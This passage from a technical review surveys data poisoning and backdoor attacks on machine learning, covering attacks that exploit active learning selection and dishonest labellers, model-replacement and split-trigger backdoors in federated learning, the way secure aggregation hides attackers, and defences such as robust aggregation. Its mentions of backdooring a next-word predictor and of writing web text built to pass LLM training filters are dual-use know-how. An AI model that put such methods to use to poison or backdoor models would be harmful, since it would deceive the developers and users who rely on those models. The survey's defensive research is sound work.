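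A system can limit each user's influence before any of this is necessary. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional example less weight. If the averaging learner accepts only one value per user, an attacker with one account can shift the final estimate by 0.05 instead of 0.40, but an attacker with ten accounts can still shift it by 0.40. The poisoning budget becomes the number of accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard accounts are to get. Bursztein says similar limits elsewhere have helped create a busy black market in accounts. With a limit of five ratings per user, the 100 malicious ratings in Hillel and colleagues' test would require 20 accounts.

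## Active learning: attacks on the choice of what to label

A limit on each user's contributions restricts how much poison reaches the training program. Active learning adds another barrier, because the learner trains only on the examples it chooses to have labelled. This can keep most of the poison out, but an attacker who can influence what the learner chooses can get nearly all of it in.

The learner first trains a model on a small labelled set and uses it to score the unlabelled pool. After a person has labelled the highest-scoring examples, it retrains and scores the pool again, and continues until the labelling budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. A common acquisition function is the entropy of the model's predictions:

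$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p(y_k \mid x)\, \log p(y_k \mid x)$$

Here $p(y_k \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives class $k$. An example with two classes at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, while one with classes at 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06, so the learner would query the first example before the second. Two simpler scores are the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and least confidence, which uses only the probability of the most likely class.

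Suppose each of the 1,000 values in the averaging example comes from a measurement, and the learner can afford only 50 measurements. The attacker has supplied ten of the items, all with a true value of 1. A learner that picks items at random will measure half a poisoned item on average, so the expected shift is still 0.01. But if the acquisition function picks all ten, the shift is

$$\frac{40 \times 0 + 10 \times 1}{50} = 0.20$$

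The average of 50 honest values typically misses the true answer by about 0.08 through chance. This attack therefore does more than twice as much damage as chance, while the offline attack did about half as much.

More generally, if the learner labels $B$ of the $N$ items in the pool, including a fraction $s$ of the poisoned ones, the poison's share of the labelled data is $sN/B$ times its share of the pool. In the example, this factor is 20. With random selection, $s$ is $B/N$ on average, so the factor is 1 on average.

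Selection increases the poisoned share of the labelled data but not the number of poisoned examples in the pool, and a learner that labelled the whole pool would train on all of them anyway. If backdoors depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as they seem to in language models, an attacker may gain little from active learning compared with full labelling. Influencing the selection mostly gets poisoned examples labelled that a small labelling budget would have left out.

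### Seeding the pool

Research on attacking the selection process goes back at least to *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012). *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) describes a better-known attack on a support vector machine, where the example closest to the decision boundary is always chosen for labeling. In each round, the attacker adds one example near the boundary, choosing the one that will reduce accuracy most once labeled.

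Miller and colleagues, who criticized the spam filter attack in 2017 (a different Miller led the work on that attack), object that this attacker knows far too much. The attacker sees the exact boundary after every round and knows the true distribution of the data and labels, which even the learner doesn't know. The test used only two features, and with thousands the attacker would need many more queries to find the boundary. The attack also seems to rely on the labeller making mistakes.

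Miller and colleagues then tested a version in which every label was correct. Their attacker knows only what the learner knows. In each round, the attacker moves copies of existing examples onto the model's current decision boundary and adds the copy that the learner would benefit least from labelling. On two overlapping clouds of points, this made the model less accurate for about the first 15 labels. The model then recovered, because examples on the boundary started to help the learner as the boundary approached the right place. The attack delayed learning for much longer when the task was telling handwritten fives from sixes using 784 pixels.

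However, some of the digit images were a five and a six superimposed. The labeller in the experiment was another support vector machine, trained on the full dataset, and it had to choose one digit or the other. A person could have rejected these images as unreadable.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* describes an attack whose images look normal. Its target is a learner that has very few labels and so relies on a large pretrained network to turn each image or sound into a list of features. The learner trains only a small network on top. The attacker knows which pretrained network it uses, which is plausible because many developers use the same public ones, but doesn't know the small network. For each image $x$, the attacker looks for a slight change $\delta$ that minimises

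$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - \mu \rVert + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert$$

where $f$ is the pretrained network, $\mu$ is a fixed list of features and $\beta$ controls how visible the change is. The attacker sets every feature in $\mu$ to zero, which is very unusual in real data. A bird and a horse altered in this way still look like a bird and a horse to a person, but they look identical to the small network. The labeller correctly gives them different labels, so the small network becomes very uncertain about this combination of features and the learner asks for more examples of it.

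In the experiments, the learner started with 20 clean labels and used entropy to choose 500 more from a pool containing 500 poisoned examples:

| Data | Small network | Poison selected | Expected with random selection | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | One layer | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL-10 photographs | Two layers | 86% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
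| CIFAR-10 images | One layer | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| Ten spoken words | One layer | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |

Wasted labels may explain much of the damage. A learner that uses all 500 requests on poison has only its original 20 clean examples. The two-layer network on STL-10 got about 70 more clean examples, and its accuracy fell much less. Training the pretrained network along with the small one stopped the attack completely, but this requires many labels, which an active learner doesn't have at the start.

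### Raising the selection score

Zhi and colleagues directly attacked the acquisition function to plant a backdoor. In their scenario, a company has already deployed a model and uses active learning to adapt it to unfamiliar data. The attacker can read the model's parameters and alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but can't change labels.

The attacker starts with images of the target class that the model already finds difficult and adds a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The trigger can make the model more certain about an image, so the attacker tries many slightly blurred, brightened or noisy versions and keeps the one with the highest entropy. Zhi and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The learner labelled 10% of the pool over ten rounds. These are the CIFAR-10 results with 0.5%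 of the pool poisoned:

| How the learner chose | Poison selected without tuning | Poison selected with tuning | Backdoor success with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Selecting by entropy raised the poison's share of the newly labelled data from 0.5% to about 4.5%. The tests used either 0.5% or 1% poison, and the highest success rate was 94%. Accuracy on clean images didn't noticeably change.

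The trigger also has to be easy to learn. In one test, a different trigger worked only about 10% of the time, even when Zhi and colleagues included all the poisoned samples in the training set.

Poison tuned for entropy sampling also worked against least-confidence sampling, but much less well against margin sampling. This may be because the model finds two classes almost equally likely for many clean images, so the poison has more competition for selection. Keeping the acquisition function secret could therefore offer some protection, at least until the attacker works out which one the learner uses.

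The attacker's knowledge of the model mattered more. Two equally accurate models can be uncertain about different images. When the attacker tuned the poisoned images on a different model, the learner selected them no more often, and the backdoor worked no better, than under random selection.

An attacker can get around this by querying the real model. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) considers an outsider who can submit images and see how the model classifies them. In the paper's example, a company uses a model to block racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements with a barely visible trigger, and the labeller marks them as acceptable. After the model has trained on them, the attacker adds the same trigger to racist advertisements to get them past the model.

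The attack works only if the learner selects the harmless images, the labeller gives them the label the attacker wants, and the model learns the trigger. The attacker trains a neural network to generate the trigger, penalising triggers that are too visible or leave the target model too confident. One version of the attack uses the model's confidence scores and knowledge of the acquisition function. The other uses only the predicted label and treats a wrong prediction as a sign that the model is probably uncertain. The attacker can make the trigger several times stronger when using the backdoor, because labellers won't see those images.

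The learner in these experiments scored images by margin and labelled any that fell below a fixed threshold, so poisoned images didn't have to compete with clean ones for a limited number of places. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, the backdoor could work over 90% of the time after training on poison that made up less than 0.1% of the data. When the attacker could see only predicted labels, the average success rate was 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN. Generating the trigger took up to 520,000 queries, so a limit on queries per user would make it much harder.

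Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tested selection and labelling on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that uses active learning and sends the chosen images to paid workers. Every poisoned image met the service's default selection rule in June 2020. Workers gave 98.1% of the poisoned images the label the attacker wanted, and labelled 99.1% of clean images correctly. The researchers did not retrain a model on the results. At the time, SageMaker also let the current model label images it was confident about and used those labels in training. An attacker might exploit this by making the model confidently mislabel an image, so that no person checks it.

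### Before or after selection

All these attackers add poison before selection, so some of it may never reach training. An attacker who could alter examples after selection wouldn't have this problem. Zhi and colleagues estimated the difference by forcing all the poison into the first round of training, which gave a success rate of 46.0% on CIFAR-10. The normal attack reached 43.7% when the poison was well tuned and the learner selected examples by entropy, so a well-informed attacker loses very little by acting before selection. With random selection, the success rate was only 16.4%.

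However, the attacker may get only one good chance to have poison selected. The learner selected most of the tuned poison either in the first round or not at all, because retraining changed which images the model was uncertain about. To get poison selected in later rounds, the attacker would have to see each new model and add fresh poison, as in the 2014 attack.

Poisoning before selection is much more realistic for an outsider, who may only need to upload a file. Changing examples after selection normally requires access to the company's systems. The main exception is the labeller, who sees the selected examples as part of the job.

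### Dishonest labellers

A dishonest labeller can do damage without influencing selection, because the learner has already chosen the examples it expects to learn most from. In the averaging example, a labeller who handles five of the 50 items and reports 1 for each shifts the estimate by 0.10 if the true values of those five average 0.

A single false label can do far more damage when each label determines which item the learner asks about next. Suppose 1,000 items are in order, with the first 700 in one class and the rest in another. An active learner can find the cutoff with about ten labels by asking about the middle item, discarding half the list and repeating. If the labeller lies about item 500, the learner discards the half that contains the true cutoff. The learner will then place the cutoff near 500 and misclassify about 200 items, even if every later answer is honest. One false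 label among 1,000 would hardly affect a learner trained on labels for the whole list.

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, tested a way to catch dishonest labellers. The learner keeps a secret set of images with trusted labels and checks the model against it after each round. If accuracy falls too far, three other people relabel the newest images. The learner discards any image they disagree about and lowers its trust in the original labeller if all three contradict them. If each person is right 93.91% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the three is right is

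$$1 - (1 - 0.9391)^3 \approx 0.9998$$

This doesn't guarantee that their shared answer is correct, but it makes it very unlikely that all three will make the same mistake.

The test used 3,000 images of airplanes and frogs. One of the eleven labellers always called airplanes frogs, and the others made mistakes 5% of the time. The method reached its target accuracy of 89% with about a third of the images labelled. A learner that chose images at random and didn't check the labels reached only about 50%, no better than guessing.

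Lin and colleagues also added artificial training examples and changed how the learner selected images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checks contributed. Even without a malicious labeller, their method needed 572 labels on average to reach the target, compared with 1,186 for the other learner. The checks begin only when accuracy falls, so they would probably miss a backdoor like Zhi and colleagues'.

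### Honest labels and random choices

Honest labelling limits what an attacker can do, and Wang and colleagues' theorem on labelling oracles shows that it can make some targets impossible to achieve. But the attack on pretrained features depends on correct labels, and both backdoor attacks work even when labels are correct. Letting labellers say they are unsure may help a little. In the SageMaker test, workers were unsure about 8.6% of the poisoned crayfish images in one group and none of the clean ones.

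Another defence is to mix selection rules. Miller and colleagues tried a learner that usually picked the example expected to improve the model most and otherwise picked the one closest to the decision boundary. On the handwritten digits, using the first rule 75% of the time made the error fall quickly and steadily despite the attack. When there was no attack, the proportion made little difference. Choosing every example at random also resisted the attack but was less efficient without one.

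In the averaging example, mixing in random choices helps much less. If the learner chooses 75% of its 50 items at random, the acquisition function still picks 12 or 13, enough to include all ten poisoned items, and the shift is still 0.20. With 90% random choices, the acquisition function picks only five, and the shift falls to about 0.10. Miller and colleagues' attacker added a new example in every round and relied on the learner choosing it each time, so replacing most of those choices with random ones helped more. Random choices are therefore a better defence against an attacker who relies on many poisoned examples than against one who needs the learner to choose only a few.

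### Guarantees and what they cost in labels

Many active learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees work by elimination. They keep a list of rules that could still be correct, ask for a label only when those rules disagree, and permanently discard rules that make too many mistakes. Chen, Du and Jamieson point out in *Corruption Robust Active Learning* that a few false labels early on can eliminate the best rule, and the learner may never recover even if all later labels are uncorrupted. If the learner instead gets a label for every example, the damage fades as uncorrupted labels accumulate.

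Tolerating a few more mistakes before discarding a rule is enough if false labels never make up more than about an eighth of the total at any of the points where the algorithm eliminates rules. For the general case, Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that never discards a rule completely. It asks for a label with a probability that depends on how good the competing rules seem, so a rule that did badly early on can recover. If an attacker corrupts $C$ of the $n$ labels in a stream, the algorithm's error is higher than the best rule's by at most about

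$$\varepsilon + \frac{C}{n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the learner is aiming for. The algorithm needs about $C$ more labels than it would without corruption, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 false labels in a stream of 100,000, that would mean roughly 1,000 extra labels and one percentage point of extra error. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to what has happened so far, but it covers only false labels, and the algorithm is too slow for many kinds of model.

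Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, allow the attacker to change both examples and labels, and give a guarantee for individual predictions. Their learner goes through a pool of $m$ examples, of which the attacker may have corrupted a fraction $\eta$. It asks for a label only if there is disagreement among the rules that have made at most $\eta m$ mistakes so far. At the end, it makes a guaranteed prediction only where all the remaining rules agree. The prediction must be correct if the attacker stayed within the budget and one of the original rules was perfect on clean data. The number of labels is roughly

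$$\theta \eta m + \theta d$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $d$ measures how complex the set of rules is, and $\theta$, the disagreement coefficient, measures how widely nearly correct rules can disagree. The first term is there because an adaptive attacker could corrupt every one of the first $\eta m$ examples the learner asks about.

For linear classifiers with nine features and data spread evenly through a ball, $\theta$ is at most about 9.4. With 100,000 examples and 0.1% poison, the formula gives about 1,000 labels. With 1% poison it gives about 9,500, and with 11% the number exceeds the size of the pool, so active learning no longer saves any labels.

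The learner also has to withhold its guarantee on some inputs. In the same setting with 1% poison and enough data, Balcan and colleagues show that it can guarantee more than 80% of its predictions. This lower bound falls as the number of features grows. With 784 features, as in the digit images, it is zero, though the true share might be higher.

### Automated selection for language models

Zhi and colleagues suggest that attackers could exploit any system that scores data to decide what to train on. Language model developers use automated quality filters to choose web pages, and an attacker could write text designed to pass them. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to target 190,000 pages, but this would fall to about 10,000 if the filters let through every page with usable comments. This is the best case for the attacker, because the filters score the whole page and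 the attacker controls only a comment.

A fixed filter may be easier to exploit than an active learner, since the attacker doesn't have to keep up with a changing model. Some filters are also public, so an attacker could test poison on them and post only what passes. Zhang and colleagues tested Poison Fountain's output on such filters.

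## Distributed training: attackers who send updates as well as data

An attacker who crafts text to pass a quality filter, or images for an active learner to select, can only supply examples, and the learner still computes every update. In distributed training, participants also compute updates, and a dishonest participant can send made-up ones.

Most research on this concerns federated learning. In round $t$, the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to $m$ of the $n$ participants, and each returns the difference between $\theta_t$ and their own locally trained parameters $\theta_i$. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's next step as

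$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\theta_i - \theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the server's own learning rate. If $\eta = n/m$, the new model is the plain average of the participants' models. A smaller $\eta$ moves the shared model only part of the way there.

Besides making up updates, a corrupt participant has other advantages over someone who supplies data to a central learner. The participant usually sees the model, may take part many times and can improve their chances of being picked for training. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that Google's Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker can keep devices plugged in during the day, when most honest users' phones are unavailable. Goldblum and colleagues add that the attacker can put any false label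 on any example, because nobody else sees the data.

Distributed training narrows the attacker's reach in one respect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that earlier poisoning research usually gave the attacker a significant share of the training data, whereas a corrupt participant controls the whole training process but only on one or a few devices. To control more devices, an attacker has to register fake participants or compromise real ones, the two routes that *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes.

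### Why plain averaging fails

Suppose 1,000 participants each hold one value between −1 and 1 and send it to a server, which takes the average. The 999 honest values average 0. A single attacker who wants the answer to be $c$ sends 1,000 times $c$:

$$\frac{999 \times 0 + 1000c}{1000} = c$$

The attacker sends 5,000 to make the average 5, which no set of honest values could produce. Real honest values wouldn't average exactly 0, but they would come close enough for the attacker to get very near 5 without seeing anyone else's value.

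Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. They were writing about machines that share one training job, some of them Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction. Suppose the server combines the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ by any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ in which no weight is zero. One Byzantine participant can make the result equal any chosen $U$ by sending

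$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server knows which participants to give a weight of zero. To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker has to see everyone else's update first, which a participant in federated learning normally can't do. In the averaging example, though, the attacker can get very close to $U$ without seeing the other updates.

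If the server clips every message to the range −1 to 1 before averaging, one attacker can shift the answer by only 0.001 and ten can shift it by 0.01, the same as in offline, centralised training. Repeating the round barely changes this. If participants send the difference between their value and the current estimate, ten attackers can keep sending 1 however high the estimate goes, but the honest participants pull it back, and it settles at 10/990, or about 0.0101.

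The unlimited harm therefore comes from unrestricted messages rather than from spreading the work over 1,000 machines. A central learner that accepted values of any size would be just as exposed. The remedy is harder than the averaging example suggests, because an update to a neural network has millions of coordinates, and clipping its overall size still leaves the attacker free to choose its direction.

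### Replacing the shared model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned the weakness of averaging into a way to plant backdoors. Their attacker trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor, then tries to make the server adopt it. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, which they tend to do once the model has nearly converged, the attacker needs to send

$$\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - \theta_t)$$

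The server multiplies this by $\eta/n$ and gets $X$. In the experiments the scaling factor $n/\eta$ was about 100. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor a little each round and check how well the backdoor works in the next model the server sends.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, with 100 participants and ten picked per round. The backdoor made the model classify certain cars, such as those in front of a striped wall, as birds. The other experiment trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 picked per round. Its backdoors made the model complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In both experiments, a single attacker who took part in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the normal task. An attacker who only poisoned their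 own data and then trained normally had no success after one round.

With repeated turns, data poisoning worked but needed far more participants than model replacement. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of participants and replacing the model was as effective as controlling 20% and poisoning data. For word prediction, about eight attackers replacing the model were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning needed 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results. Part of the gap between the two methods comes from the server's settings. On CIFAR-10, the server divided each update by 100, and only the attacker replacing the model multiplied theirs by 100 to compensate.

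How long a backdoor lasted after the attacker left depended on the phrase it used and when it was planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed the single-turn attacks for 95 more rounds, and most faded gradually. Even a poor backdoor, which ended a common phrase with an uncommon word, worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors that used unusual phrases lasted longer, probably because few honest participants had data that would overwrite them. In a run of 10,000 rounds, honest updates soon erased backdoors planted near the start, when the model was still changing quickly, but those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last.

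### One attacker among ten

A few months later, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar attack with ten participants, all of whom took part in every round. The single attacker trained the model to classify one sandal from Fashion-MNIST as a sneaker, then multiplied the resulting update by ten to make up for the averaging. After three rounds the model misclassified the sandal with very high confidence, and it still learned to classify other images well.

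The same attacker tried data poisoning, adding 1,000 copies of the sandal with the false label to their share of the data, which would have been about 6,000 images. The attack had no effect. Bhagoji and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on centralised training, in which about 50 poisoned examples were enough. The earlier work used different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that federated averaging can make data poisoning harder, because updates from nine honest participants counteract the attacker's in every round.

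A server that checked the accuracy of each update could have spotted the simple attack, since the attacker's own model did badly on ordinary images. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier version that alternates between training for the false answer and training to resemble an honest participant. It passed the accuracy check and still made the shared model give the false answer.

They also measured how much the attacker gained by studying the model's past changes. After each round, the attacker subtracts their own contribution from the change in the shared model, which shows what everyone else sent, and then assumes the others will send the same again. The table gives the model's confidence in the planted answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

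| Round | Simple attack | Simple, with estimate | Stealthy attack | Stealthy, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

The estimate gave the stealthy attacker a head start of about one round. All four versions began from the current model, so these figures don't measure the benefit of seeing the model.

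Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker has to take part in every round to keep the backdoor in the model. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that replacing the whole model fails if it hasn't yet converged. An attacker who can take part in only one round, late in training, would do better with replacement.

### Participants who poison only their data

Altering updates requires tampering with the training software. Tolpegin and colleagues asked what participants could do without that skill, simply by changing labels on their own devices. They trained image classifiers with 50 participants, five of them picked at random in each of 200 rounds. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attackers relabelled all their dogs as cats. These were the losses in recall, the share of real dogs that the model recognised:

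| Share of participants attacking | Loss in recall for dogs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

At 40% the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because accuracy on the other classes barely changed. The damage at small shares is modest compared with what one attacker could do by replacing the model.

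The damage also disappeared quickly. If the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up as good as an unattacked one. If they joined after round 75, recall dropped sharply in rounds that included several attackers and recovered in rounds with fewer. The final result therefore depended on who took part in the last few rounds. Recall for the targeted class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, when the final round included at least one attacker than when it included none. If 10% of participants are attackers, the chance of at least one in the final round is about 42%, so a server that keeps the last model by default takes an avoidable risk.

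The averaging learner with a fixed step size recovers in the same way. The effect of mislabelled dog examples fades quickly because every honest participant has correctly labelled ones.

### Splitting a trigger among attackers

Several attackers can split a backdoor trigger between them. In *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the trigger is a pattern of four small bars, and each of four attackers trains on images that contain just one bar. The complete pattern then triggers the backdoor, even though no participant trained on it. Xie and colleagues compared this with a single attacker who used the complete trigger. Each round had ten participants, and each attacker sent one malicious update, scaled up by a factor of 100. After 50 rounds, the split backdoor still worked 89% of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 21% for the single attacker's backdoor. Xie and colleagues concluded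 that splitting the trigger made the attack more persistent and harder to detect.

Many later papers adopted this view, but the comparison behind it used four attackers on one side and one on the other. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed nineteen studies and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers all using the complete one. They then ran that comparison in 875 training runs, mostly with four attackers among 100 participants. Adding attackers increased the attack's success rate in every configuration they measured, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when they tuned the settings of both versions equally.

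They also repeated the original test on CIFAR-10. After 100 rounds of honest training, the four attackers with a split trigger kept a success rate 8.5 points higher than the single attacker's, which agrees with the 2020 result. But four attackers who all used the complete trigger kept a rate 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's, and a single attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the advantage therefore came from attacking four times, which amounts to a larger poisoning budget.

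Splitting did help on three datasets when Lian and colleagues moved the four pieces to the corners of the image. The split trigger beat the complete one by up to 18.5 points after 100 honest rounds. Contrary to what the 2020 paper implied, the models had in effect learned several triggers, since a single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole. Anyone who tests a repaired model only on the complete pattern could therefore miss the others.

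Persistence is harder to judge from the wider literature, because twelve of the nineteen studies did not measure what happened after the attackers stopped. One study that did measure this gave 14 attackers overlapping combinations of the pieces. After 120 rounds without the attackers, the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on road signs.

### When the server can't see the updates

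A server that inspects individual updates has a good chance of noticing a crude attack. Tolpegin and colleagues found that updates from participants who trained on flipped labels formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only one participant in 50 was dishonest. But updates can reveal a lot about the private data behind them, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates.

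*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes the standard method. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to their update and the other subtracts. Every message then looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all the messages. The participants do this for each coordinate of the update, using whole numbers that wrap around at some limit $k$. The protocol still works if up to a third of the devices drop out partway through, and it protects honest participants' privacy even if up to a third are malicious and the attacker can see everything on the server.

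Secure aggregation hides the attacker's update just as it hides everyone else's, so the server can't clip an oversized message, compare one update with another or trace a bad result to whoever caused it. The server also can't switch from averaging to a rule such as the median without a new protocol. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) warns that secure aggregation makes attacks particularly hard to detect and correct. Wrapping at $k$ gives little protection, because $k$ has to be large enough to hold the sum of everyone's updates. In the averaging example, that sum can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, so one hidden message can still move the average anywhere between −1 and 1.

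Asking participants to clip their own updates doesn't help if the attacker can ignore the request. *RoFL* (2021) instead makes them prove that they have complied. Each participant sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden update is within a size limit and reveals nothing else about it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains the commitments that make this possible. In simplified form, a participant locks in a number $u_i$ by publishing

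$$C_i = g^{u_i} h^{r_i}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r_i$ is a secret random number. Nobody can feasibly work out $u_i$ from $C_i$, and the participant can't later claim to have used a different number. Multiplying all the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the updates, so the server can check the total without opening any single one. The limit can apply to each coordinate separately or to the length of the whole update. Limiting the length costs considerably more, because participants also have to commit to the square of every coordinate and prove that it is within range.

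In the averaging example, a proof that every hidden value lies between −1 and 1 brings the shift that ten attackers can cause back down to 0.01. A size limit is less effective for neural networks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against a server that clipped every update and added random noise to the average, with 1,000 participants per round. One attacker was no longer enough, but 50 attackers, or 5% of the round, still succeeded for some phrases. Limits tight enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much less accurate.

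The proof also doesn't show where an update came from. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that updates can do damage while keeping plausible sizes and directions. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes two attacks that would probably meet any reasonable size limit. In one, the attackers calculate the average and spread of their own honest updates and shift the average by a small multiple of the spread. In the other, Mimic, they all copy one honest participant's update, which gives that participant's data far too much weight. If ten attackers copied a participant whose value was 1, they would shift the average by 0.01, the same as ten poisoned values. But they would first have to see that participant's update, and secure aggregation would normally hide it from them too.

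*SAFELearning* (2021) gives up a little privacy to make detection possible. It assigns participants to random groups and looks for outliers among the groups' results. If the averaging example used 100 groups of ten, an attacker who sent 1,000 would stand out because no honest group's total could exceed 10, but an attacker who sent 1 would still go unnoticed.

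## Robust aggregation and the number of participants an attacker needs

A server that can see individual updates can replace averaging with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of any small group of participants. An attacker then needs to control more participants, and the number depends partly on the rule and partly on how much honest participants' data differs.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

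To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that participants sent for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if the number of participants is even.

Suppose the 990 honest participants in the averaging example hold values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and ten attackers all send 1,000. The middle of the sorted list moves up by five honest values, which are about 0.002 apart, so the median rises from 0 to about 0.01, the same as if the attackers had all sent 1.

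The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter. The server removes the $\beta$ largest and the $\beta$ smallest, then averages the rest. It should set $\beta$ to at least the number of attackers. With $\beta = 10$, the server discards all ten messages of 1,000, but it also discards the ten lowest honest values. The average of the remaining 980 is again about 0.01.

Clipping every message to the range −1 to 1 and then averaging gives similar protection against a few attackers:

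| Attackers among 1,000 | Shift in clipped average | Shift in median or trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 499 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.50 | No limit |

The clipped average does better here when there are many attackers, but it works only if the server knows the range of honest values.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. If there are $n$ participants and at most $f$ attackers, the server does the following:

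1. Measure the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, add up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours.
3. Choose the update with the smallest total and discard all the others.

If the ten attackers in the example all send 1, Krum chooses an honest value of about 0.02. Multi-Krum, a variant, selects several updates and averages them. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then takes a kind of trimmed mean of them.

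### What a robust rule can guarantee

A general definition of robustness comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule $F$ is robust against $f$ attackers if, for every group $S$ of $n - f$ participants,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The server doesn't know who is honest, so the condition has to hold for every group that might be the honest one. The right-hand side is a coefficient $\kappa$ times the spread of the group's updates. If honest participants all send the same update, the rule has to return exactly that update.

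No aggregation rule can reliably recover the honest participants' value once half the participants are corrupt. Suppose 500 participants send 0 and 500 send 1. The correct answer is 0 if the first group is honest and 1 if the second group is, but the server receives the same messages in both cases.

A similar argument limits what a rule can achieve against fewer attackers. Suppose 990 participants send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten are attackers, the honest participants all agree and the rule must return 0. But the ten could be honest people with unusual data, while ten attackers hide among those who sent 0. The honest average is then 10/990, or about 0.01, and the rule still returns 0. Working through the general case shows that $\kappa$ can never be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$. Leaving out constant factors, Allouah and colleagues calculate these coefficients:

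| Rule | Coefficient $\kappa$ | 10 attackers in 1,000 | 250 attackers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $r = \frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| Median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.02 | 2.25 |

The coefficients for Krum and the median stay near 1 even when there are almost no attackers. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses a stricter definition, which requires the error to shrink to zero as the share of attackers does.

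### Why differences between honest participants help attackers

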